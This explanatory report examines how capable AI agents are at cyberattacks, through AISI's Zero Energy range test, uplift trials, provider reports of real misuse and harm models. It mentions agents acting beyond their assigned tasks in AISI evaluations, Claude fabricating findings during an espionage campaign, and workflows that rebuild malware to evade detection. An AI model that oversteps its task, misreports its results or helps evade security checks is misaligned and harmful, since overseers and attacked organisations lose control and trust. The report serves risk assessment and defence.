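Designers built a route to the target into the earlier ranges. AISI deliberately planted none in Zero Energy. The NCSC had reviewed the design without finding a complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. An agent therefore cannot assume that there is an intended solution, as it can in even a difficult CTF, and if it succeeds, it has found a weakness that the network's builders did not know about.

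The agents started on a Kali Linux machine with a connection to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. As proof, they had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, which serves the same purpose as a flag. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026 and compared it with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices.

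| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but its true success rate could be as low as 76 per cent (Wilson interval). The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be due to chance.

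GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some news reports gave this as the model's time, but the median run took almost three times as long. The median run was also much longer and more expensive than Incalmo's attacks of 2025, which used known flaws and specialised software, whereas the Astra models had to do their own research.

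AISI's technical report says the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. It had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had differed much less in tests on single challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following average success rates on three groups of separate tasks.

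| Type of single challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

On network-attack challenges, the older model scored only six points below GPT-6 Astra, but it never completed Zero Energy. This is partly because the risk of failure compounds over linked steps. A model with a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at each step has only a 14 per cent chance of completing 32 steps. The rest is probably because Zero Energy required research, which short challenges do not. Scores on the single challenges were also close to the maximum, so they could not show how far ahead GPT-6 Astra was.

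### What limits the Zero Energy result

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine. AISI had intended them to break into the externally visible computers first, and its own review of the range missed the error. The models still had no login details, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker already inside the network. The result therefore shows that they could take control of the network from within, but not that they could have entered it from outside.

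The error does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same unintended access and still failed, and the models had to get past the remaining protections to reach the administrator's password.

AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the scores do not show what an ordinary customer could achieve with the public versions. The developer can also monitor how people use those versions.

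No person or AI system responded to the attack. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team that could investigate alarms, disconnect a computer or change a password. The median attack took 15 hours, which would give such a team time to act if it noticed the intrusion. Irregular's figure of 52 per cent for avoiding detection suggests that GPT-6 Astra was still weak at this, although Irregular used different tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC urged organisations to strengthen their defences after the test, but also said that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

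Two further choices made the network easier to attack. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts and security, and the test gives little evidence about attacks on those. It is less clear whether these differences made the network easier or harder to attack than a real one. A larger network takes longer to explore, but it usually has more forgotten machines and careless configurations. Zero Energy had no old systems or real users, which often give attackers a way in. The NCSC noted that it may have been more secure than many networks in use.

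Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In its tests, the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, but the two findings conflict only if AISI and Irregular use the word in the same way. Zero Energy had a protective feature turned off and allowed unintended access to internal services, so it may have been less secure than Irregular's hardest targets. Differences in budget or agent software could also explain the disagreement.

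### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these limits, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the agent's performance. AISI also takes the models' unfamiliar research behaviour as a sign that they can do more than this test showed.

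*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI tightened its controls on internet access after agents acted outside their assigned tasks in several evaluations during 2026. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off, so the models could not look up documentation or download additional tools, which most real attackers can do.

These are good reasons to treat the result as a minimum for what the models can do under similar conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, so better tools could hardly raise its score on this range, but they might make the attack faster or cheaper, or let the model handle a harder network. The result is not a minimum for attacks on real organisations, because correcting the router error, adding a security team or turning the missing protection back on could each lower the success rate, and AISI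 did not test by how much.

The same distinction matters for OpenAI's "Critical" risk level for hacking, whose definition includes devising new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to that description, though it is unclear how hardened it was.

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the range can now distinguish them only by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 36 per cent of its predecessor's median time and 39 per cent of the cost. AISI plans a new version of the range with stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two positions should show how much of an attack the models can carry out without first being given access.

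## People using models to attack, in trials and in real incidents

AISI's network tests measured what a model can do alone. How much the same model helps a person depends on what that person could already do. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who use a model with similar people who do not. Two trials of attack skill, with models from 2024 and 2025, found little statistically significant uplift. Over the same period, companies reported real attackers who seemed to get a great deal of help from models.

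### Why a model's score does not give its uplift

Suppose a person solves a type of task with probability h and a model solves it alone with probability m. If their failures are independent, and the person can tell when either has succeeded, the two together solve it with probability 1 − (1 − h)(1 − m). The uplift, or increase in the person's chance of success, is therefore m(1 − h). The table applies this to a model that solves 30 per cent of the tasks, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Cybench when Anthropic spoke of undergraduate-level skill.

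| Person | Alone | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 33.5% | 28.5 points |
| Intermediate | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Expert | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The same model helps the beginner almost ten times as much as it helps the expert. In practice the beginner may benefit less than this, because someone who cannot judge an answer may spend an hour following a wrong one. An expert can even do worse with a model than without one, by spending time on suggestions that don't work. The formula can also underestimate the benefit, since a person and a model sometimes solve together what neither could solve alone.

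Uplift also depends on whether the model is a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot's user has to carry out its advice, but a beginner who can start an agent may get nearly the agent's full score. Because h is close to zero for a beginner, the uplift would then be roughly m.

### Meta's trial of 2024

Meta ran an early trial for the release of its open-weight model Llama 3 405B, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine on Hack The Box with only search engines for help, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chatbot. The researchers divided each attack into phases, from exploring the target to gaining higher privileges on it, and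 counted how many each person completed.

With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and were about nine minutes faster per phase. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster per phase. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant, because results varied widely between participants. No novice completed every phase of either attack. Novices reported less mental effort and felt that they learned faster, while the experts' comments were mixed. One expert said the model was good at weighing next steps but poor at identifying a specific exploit to try.

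Everyone worked without the model first, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Participants may have done better in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first. Wan and colleagues point this out, along with two effects that would have lowered performance in the second hour. Some people were short of time because the session ran into their meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. Having half the participants start with the model would have balanced out the learning effect.

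In separate tests, Llama 3 models attacked a Windows server on their own in 85 runs, and every exploit attempt failed. The uncertain 22 per cent gain suggests that a model that fails at exploitation may still help a novice with the earlier phases of an attack.

### The RAND trial of 2025 and 2026

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI. Some were novices and others had more technical experience, but none were meant to represent expert attackers. They attempted three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the subject of Anthropic's "undergraduate"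 verdict, and stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| | Meta | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 novices, 31 experts | 157 novices and technical participants |
| Comparison | The same people, earlier, with search engines | A separate group without AI |
| Time | One hour with the model, one without | Eight hours |
| Novices | 22% more phases completed | 18 points more likely to complete the easiest chain |
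| More skilled group | 6% fewer phases completed | 5 points more likely to complete the easiest chain |

Meta's percentages are relative changes in the number of phases, while RAND's are differences in completion rates, so they are not directly comparable. But in both trials the novices appeared to gain more than the skilled group, as the formula predicts.

Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates for completing whole chains were generally not significant. Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which the researchers interpret as AI helping them get started by giving them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. These ratios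 were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would make the ratios understate how much AI sped people up.

Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards in place. A person using an open-weight model retrained not to refuse would not lose time to refusals.

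### What small samples and short tasks can show

Groups of this size cannot establish an 18-point difference, though a real difference that large would matter a great deal. Suppose that half of the 157 participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 38 per cent completed the easiest chain with AI and 20 per cent without it. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 points, which is compatible both with no uplift and with AI nearly tripling the number of successful novices. These completion rates are invented, but other plausible rates give a similarly wide interval.

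The number of participants needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a rise from 20 to 38 per cent, n is 96. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, it is about 1,560. Trials with a few dozen people per group can therefore rule out very large effects, but a small uplift for skilled users is practically impossible to detect this way.

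Tasks that are too hard can also hide uplift. If nobody in either group finishes a task, the measured uplift is zero, even if AI helped people complete most of it. RAND's two harder chains came close to this. Counting completed phases, as Meta did, captures some of that partial progress. One-hour sessions also poorly represent attackers who can practise with a model for months.

In NeuroGrid, a contest on Hack The Box, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams each attempted at least one of 36 challenges, and the AI teams completed significantly more, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Hack The Box describes the event as the largest controlled comparison of its kind. However, the comparison is of limited use despite its size, because teams chose their own group and those that had already built an agent were probably more skilled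 or more committed than the rest.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of how an agent framework changes the way a novice starts learning to solve CTFs. A small study like this can identify where beginners get stuck, which a completion rate doesn't show, but it can't give a reliable effect size.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) did find an improvement in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, a user study of defensive work. With a model's help, 34 people raised fewer false alarms when sorting phishing emails, and another 24 missed fewer intrusions. Each participant can make many of these short, separate judgements, whereas an attack chain gives one result per person after hours of work.

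### The same tasks with an agent

RAND's result was out of date before it was published in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the same team gave the trial's challenges to the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding.

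They included the harder tasks, which almost no participant had completed in eight hours with a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry them out. This is plausible, but they did not test it on novices. A researcher who knows a task is solvable and can recognise a stalled process has some advantage over a beginner. One model also used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, which made its run quicker and cheaper than a fresh attempt.

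The models in the comparison were newer and also worked as agents, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. A trial that gave novices agents built on 2025 models could separate the two effects, and would also show how much a student-level model could have helped with a better setup. Incalmo's success with models as small as Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the setup matters a great deal.

The practice systems had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need them, since defenders may also have help from AI.

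### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how a criminal the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially from at least 17 organisations in a month. Claude explored networks, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and drafted the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic could see this work because it passed through Claude. It inferred that one person had achieved the effect of a whole criminal team, but it had no comparable attacker without AI to compare with. The attacker also contributed a good deal, including written instructions on preferred methods and on how to choose targets. Anthropic's later report on the espionage campaign adds that the intrusions began with compromised remote-access connections. Claude had helped search thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerabilities.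 GTG-2002 therefore seems to have known how an attack should proceed, but used Claude throughout.

The second criminal, GTG-5004, is a better example of low skill. This UK-based seller offered ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic observed the seller using Claude to write and correct the code, analysed the resulting software and found it capable. It wrote that the seller "appears" unable to build the software alone, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the seller more firmly as a cybercriminal with "only basic coding skills".

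The requests support that description but don't prove it. A competent programmer may also ask a model for things that would take time to write by hand, and the company cannot tell how much the seller already knew. The report documents the software and the advertisements but no victim. Its example messages are simulations based on the originals, so outside readers cannot judge the seller's actual questions.

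GTG-5004 is also the case closest in time to the "undergraduate" verdict, which Anthropic published two months after the first advertisement on 17 January 2025. If the seller built the first version with Claude, the model was no stronger than those Anthropic described as approaching undergraduate level. The more advanced features came after months of further prompting.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

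In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Several copies of Claude Code worked in parallel, exploring networks, finding flaws and sorting stolen data.

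People picked the targets, approved the move from exploration to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the number and speed of requests and the pattern of activity. Thousands of requests, at times several per second, are strong evidence that nobody was typing each one, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the estimate may leave out work done elsewhere, such as building the attack software. The estimate also doesn't measure how much each task mattered to the outcome, and ten minutes spent rejecting a bad plan can decide whether an attack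 succeeds.

The group had money, professional organisation and its own software for coordinating the agents. That software tracked the attack across sessions and divided it into small tasks, much as Incalmo did in the laboratory. Most of the attack tools were ordinary open-source programs. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. People therefore had to check its results, which a beginner would probably have found harder.

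Anthropic confirmed some intrusions and notified the organisations affected, but its public report contains no technical traces for other security teams to look for, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic also says the case "likely reflects" how attackers use other companies' models, but it cannot establish this from its own records.

### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's security researchers learned about one attack from a publicly accessible server rather than from a model provider's logs. The attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data on it. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group gained access to more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These firewalls control traffic into an organisation's network.

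The firewalls' owners had left the administration pages reachable from the internet and protected them only with weak passwords. The researchers saw no use of a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write programs, and relied on well-known open-source tools once inside the networks.

The files also recorded failures, which provider reports seldom describe in such detail. The attacker repeatedly tried to exploit known flaws but found that the owners had already fixed them or that the flaws did not affect the system. When a plan failed, the attacker could not correct the exploit or find another approach, and usually moved on to an easier target. According to the notes on one victim, its most important systems were well protected.

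This is good evidence for AWS's assessment that the attacker had low to medium skill. Its view that the attacker would once have needed a larger and more skilled team is less certain. So is its attribution of particular programs to AI, which it based on the style of the code, such as comments that only repeat a function's name. Human beginners write comments like that too, but the attack plans and the use of several AI services make the overall conclusion convincing.

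### Attacks reported in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and other government, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The attackers built AI workflows that checked whether security products detected their malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

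Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, exploration or live attacks, but this is not a count of successful intrusions. It says the workflows let attackers adapt faster than defenders can, but adds "at least in theory" because it did not compare the two speeds in practice. In July 2026 Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel guests through compromised WiFi services, which corroborates part of the operation, though not necessarily AI's role in it.

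The report also describes thieves suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code, and also collected stolen access keys for GitHub, a site where developers store code. These passwords and keys gave that person access to most of their confirmed victims. In another intrusion, attackers went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third intrusion, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the attackers collected access data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

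Anthropic is careful to mark some statements as the attackers' own, such as a claim that they could remotely control customers' car chargers, but it is less careful with its heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". GTG-20006 was a capable espionage group with tools for several operating systems, so its success is weak evidence of what unskilled people can do. The thieves are better evidence, although some of them also knew how to find and combine weaknesses in business software.

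CyberScoop reports that Chinese undergraduates ran another operation in the same report, which produced exploits. "Undergraduate" here describes the people, and the models they used were probably far above the level that evaluators had called "undergraduate" when testing Claude. Attackers in the report's hacking cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models of the time, but not Claude's most capable models, Mythos and Fable.

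### Whether student-level skill was enough

| Case | Attackers' skill | Other things that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist GTG-2002 | Unclear, but had own methods | Written instructions, vulnerable remote-access systems |
| Ransomware seller GTG-5004 | Apparently low | Months of prompting |
| Espionage group GTG-1002 | High | Purpose-built agent software, open-source tools, human checks |
| Firewall attacker | Low to medium | Weak passwords, open-source tools |
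| Espionage group GTG-20006 | High | Custom malicious software, large-scale deception |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Mixed | Exposed keys, access to suppliers |

A model near undergraduate level may have been enough to write the first version of GTG-5004's ransomware. Such a model also seems capable of the firewall attacker's main tasks, which were writing scripts to try weak passwords and sort the results, although the services that person used in 2026 may have been much stronger. In both cases AI did programming that many students could do.

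The espionage campaigns required more than the model's own skill. GTG-1002's software let Claude work through long attacks when models still had trouble finishing them alone, and people supplied the judgement. With that software and human judgement, a moderately skilled model could do most of the routine work of a capable group. The group might also have succeeded without AI, but more slowly or against fewer targets.

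Criminals can also choose their victims, which participants in a trial cannot. An attacker who succeeds against only 1 target in 1,000 but tries 600,000 will break into 600. In a trial, the same person given one of those targets at random would almost certainly fail. AWS does not say how many firewalls the attacker in its report tried, but the search was broad and automated. This difference in choosing targets is probably one reason the RAND trial found so little while the company reports describe so much. A model that makes no difference against a well-run network can still do harm by making badly run ones easy to find.

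### Which attackers the reports leave out

A provider can describe only the people it catches misusing its own models. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with any provider. Providers also publish only some of the cases they catch. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, covers the largest set of such records. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the banned accounts, chosen because there was enough detail to classify what their owners had done. Most of the activity was preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 used it to move from one machine to another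 inside a network. The striking case reports therefore describe unusual users, even among those Anthropic caught.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second.

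They interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A simple calculation shows how much it could explain. Let q be the true share of riskier attackers, a the chance that one of them ends up in the data, and b the same chance for a less risky attacker. The share in the data is then

q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

If a and b are equal, the share in the data equals the true share. Suppose that they were equal in the first half of the year and q was 33.5 per cent. If a then grew to about 2.5 times b, the share in the data would reach 56 per cent without any change among the attackers. Anthropic saw more activity inside victims' networks in the second half, which is consistent with a real change, but an improved detection system would also be likely to pick up more of this activity. We therefore cannot tell from the records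 how much of the rise is real.

Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's technical skill is a weak predictor of how much help they get from AI. In the data, skill has a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. But the most skilled attackers may be missing from the data, because they may be better at avoiding detection or may not need a commercial model. If so, the correlation could be weaker in the data than among attackers in general. The company also assigned both the skill ratings and the other scores, mostly from what people typed into Claude.

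AWS did not rely on one provider's logs, but its method has a different bias. AWS could study the firewall attacker in detail because that person left the files on an open server. Attackers who make such mistakes are probably less skilled than those who do not, so this method tends to find people who fit the description of a beginner helped by AI.

Victims' records show the damage but usually not whether a model helped cause it. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security teams build a shared database linking misuse of models to actual attacks. The database could show how often suspicious requests lead to intrusions, at least for attackers who use commercial services. Using it to measure uplift would still require comparable attacks without AI, which will become harder to find as more attackers use models.

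## How a measured level becomes a judgement of risk

A test score describes what a model did under test conditions. The harm that follows also depends on how many people use the model to attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these quantities by multiplying them:

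expected harm per year = N × A × P × D

Here N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage per success. A benchmark score relates most directly to P, but a model can change any of the four.

### More attempts, no better attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. A country faces 10 expert groups and 2,000 low-skilled attackers when a student-level model becomes available. The experts learn nothing from it. The low-skilled attackers don't get better at any single attack either, but the model writes their scripts and messages, so each can make five times as many attempts.

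| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, with or without the model | 10 | 20 | 30% | $5 million | $300 million |
| Low-skilled, without the model | 2,000 | 50 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Low-skilled, with the model | 2,000 | 250 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $500 million |

Total harm doubles from $400 million to $800 million, although the best attacks are no better than before. An evaluator who tested only whether the model improves an expert's attack would correctly report no effect.

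Attackers who hurry may succeed less often. If their chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent, total harm would still rise to $600 million. The chance would have to fall to 0.1 per cent to cancel the increase. A much stronger model that only doubled the experts' success rate would add $300 million, less than the $400 million added if the hurried attackers' chance of success stayed at 0.5 per cent. In reality, the number of attempts cannot grow without limit, because attackers run out of weak targets and each attempt carries some risk of arrest.

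The calculation has to treat the two groups separately. Multiplying simple averages over all 2,010 attackers gives about $145 million for the year without the model, but the correct total is $400 million. The first figure is too low because the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage each time.

### What developers' thresholds describe

AI developers rarely estimate harm in this way. They usually define a dangerous capability in advance and commit to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has it.

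In the post that placed Claude near undergraduate level, Anthropic also judged that its models fell short of the thresholds at which it would see "substantially elevated risks to national security". The post does not define these thresholds for hacking. It says that real-world risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as human expertise and the practical difficulty of carrying out a plan. Harm to national security implies serious damage, so a rise in small thefts like the one in the example could stay below the thresholds.

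OpenAI published its definitions in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind published its own in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, also in 2025.

| Level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
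| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks so much that their overall cost falls to a tenth or less |

These definitions describe effects on attacks and do not mention students or exam-like scores. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in April 2025, although the model had solved 68 per cent of the collegiate challenges. The student-level model in the invented example doubles the harm, but it might also fall short of High because it neither runs whole operations against hardened targets nor finds vulnerabilities.

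The same model can also meet one company's definition and not the other's. Google DeepMind's level depends on cost, so a model could reach it by saving attackers a little work at every stage, without completing an attack alone. A model that completes attacks alone could reach OpenAI's High level even if it is no cheaper than a human team.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, after saying in August that it could not rule this level out. The outside evidence only partly supports the classification. Both parts of the Critical definition require hardened targets, and Irregular found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI's Zero Energy result fits the definition better, but it came three months later and the router error weakens it. On this evidence alone, GPT-6 Astra was close to the threshold in September, and calling it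 Critical was the cautious choice.

### Looking for the costly stages of an attack

To measure how much a model reduces the resources needed for an attack, a developer first has to know which parts of the attack take the most resources. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind for identifying those parts.

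Researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, together with records of past break-ins. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, ransomware and other malicious software, and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They divided each type into seven stages, from exploring the target to stealing data or causing damage. Using incident timelines and experts' cost estimates, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, money or skill from attackers.

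The arithmetic behind this is simple. If stage i of an attack costs cᵢ and a model makes it sᵢ times cheaper, the whole attack costs

C = c₁/s₁ + c₂/s₂ + … + cₙ/sₙ

Suppose that an attack takes 100 hours: 80 to develop an exploit, 15 to explore the network and 5 to write phishing messages. A model that makes the writing ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, while one that makes exploit development ten times faster saves 72. The attack then takes 28 hours, more than half of which is exploration. Because the bottleneck moves in this way, analysts have to repeat the analysis as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods whose contents change over time.

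An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 private challenges related to the bottlenecks, with 30 commands per challenge, and solved 11. It solved both of the trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The reported success rates for four groups of skills match the counts below if each challenge belongs to one group.

| Skill | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
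|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 6 of 15 (40%) | 20% to 64% |
| Developing malicious software | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11% to 60% |
| Gathering information | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2% to 44% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 1 of 16 (6%) | 1% to 28% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that evaluators pay too much attention to exploitation and too little to stages such as avoiding detection, where models showed more promise. This is reasonable advice about what to test, but it is a weak ranking of the model's skills because all four intervals overlap and the groups may differ in difficulty. The researchers themselves suggest that the detection challenges needed fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. On other challenges, the model often got commands slightly wrong or repeated small variations of a plan that had already failed.

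They judged that the AI of early 2025 mainly let attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. In the harm formula, that means more attempts at a similar level of skill. But the reported test results are success rates, and estimating hours saved from a 30 per cent success rate requires further assumptions about what an attacker does after the model fails. The 12,000 cases are also attempts to use AI, mostly visible because they involved a provider's own service, so they show what attackers wanted help with but provide little evidence of which attacks succeeded.

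### Estimating harm from benchmark scores

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as ransomware attacks that run without human help. Murray and colleagues tried to supply that link for nine scenarios. The attackers range from hobbyists who send phishing emails to the most capable state agencies, and the targets range from small companies to large power or water facilities.

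For each scenario, they first used incident data and published reports to estimate what N, A, P and D would be without useful AI. To calculate P, they split the attack into necessary steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then multiplied together the chances of each step succeeding, given that the previous one had succeeded.

Experts then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from BountyBench for steps that involve exploitation and from Cybench for most others. With ten quantities and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence for each. The experts discussed their first answers in a workshop and then revised them. Finally, a computer drew thousands of random values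 from the resulting ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for total harm.

Collecting estimates from experts takes so much of their time that Murray and colleagues did it for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

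The main results compare attacks without AI to attacks with AI at two levels of capability. One is the best performance of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench and o3 detected 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench flaws. The other is a hypothetical model that solves every task. Current AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by hobbyists, and the hypothetical model raised it further. Both levels are above that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved a third of Cybench in March 2025, so the results do not include a direct estimate of how much harm a student-level model adds.

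Murray and colleagues compare logarithms to see which quantity contributes most, because the quantities multiply. If the number of attackers doubles and their success rate rises by half, harm triples. The doubling accounts for ln 2/ln 3, or 63 per cent, of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 37 per cent. No single quantity dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Claude's written reasons include the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure. This counts against the invented example, in which attempts account for the whole increase, although the total number of attacks did rise sharply in the scenarios with the least skilled attackers.

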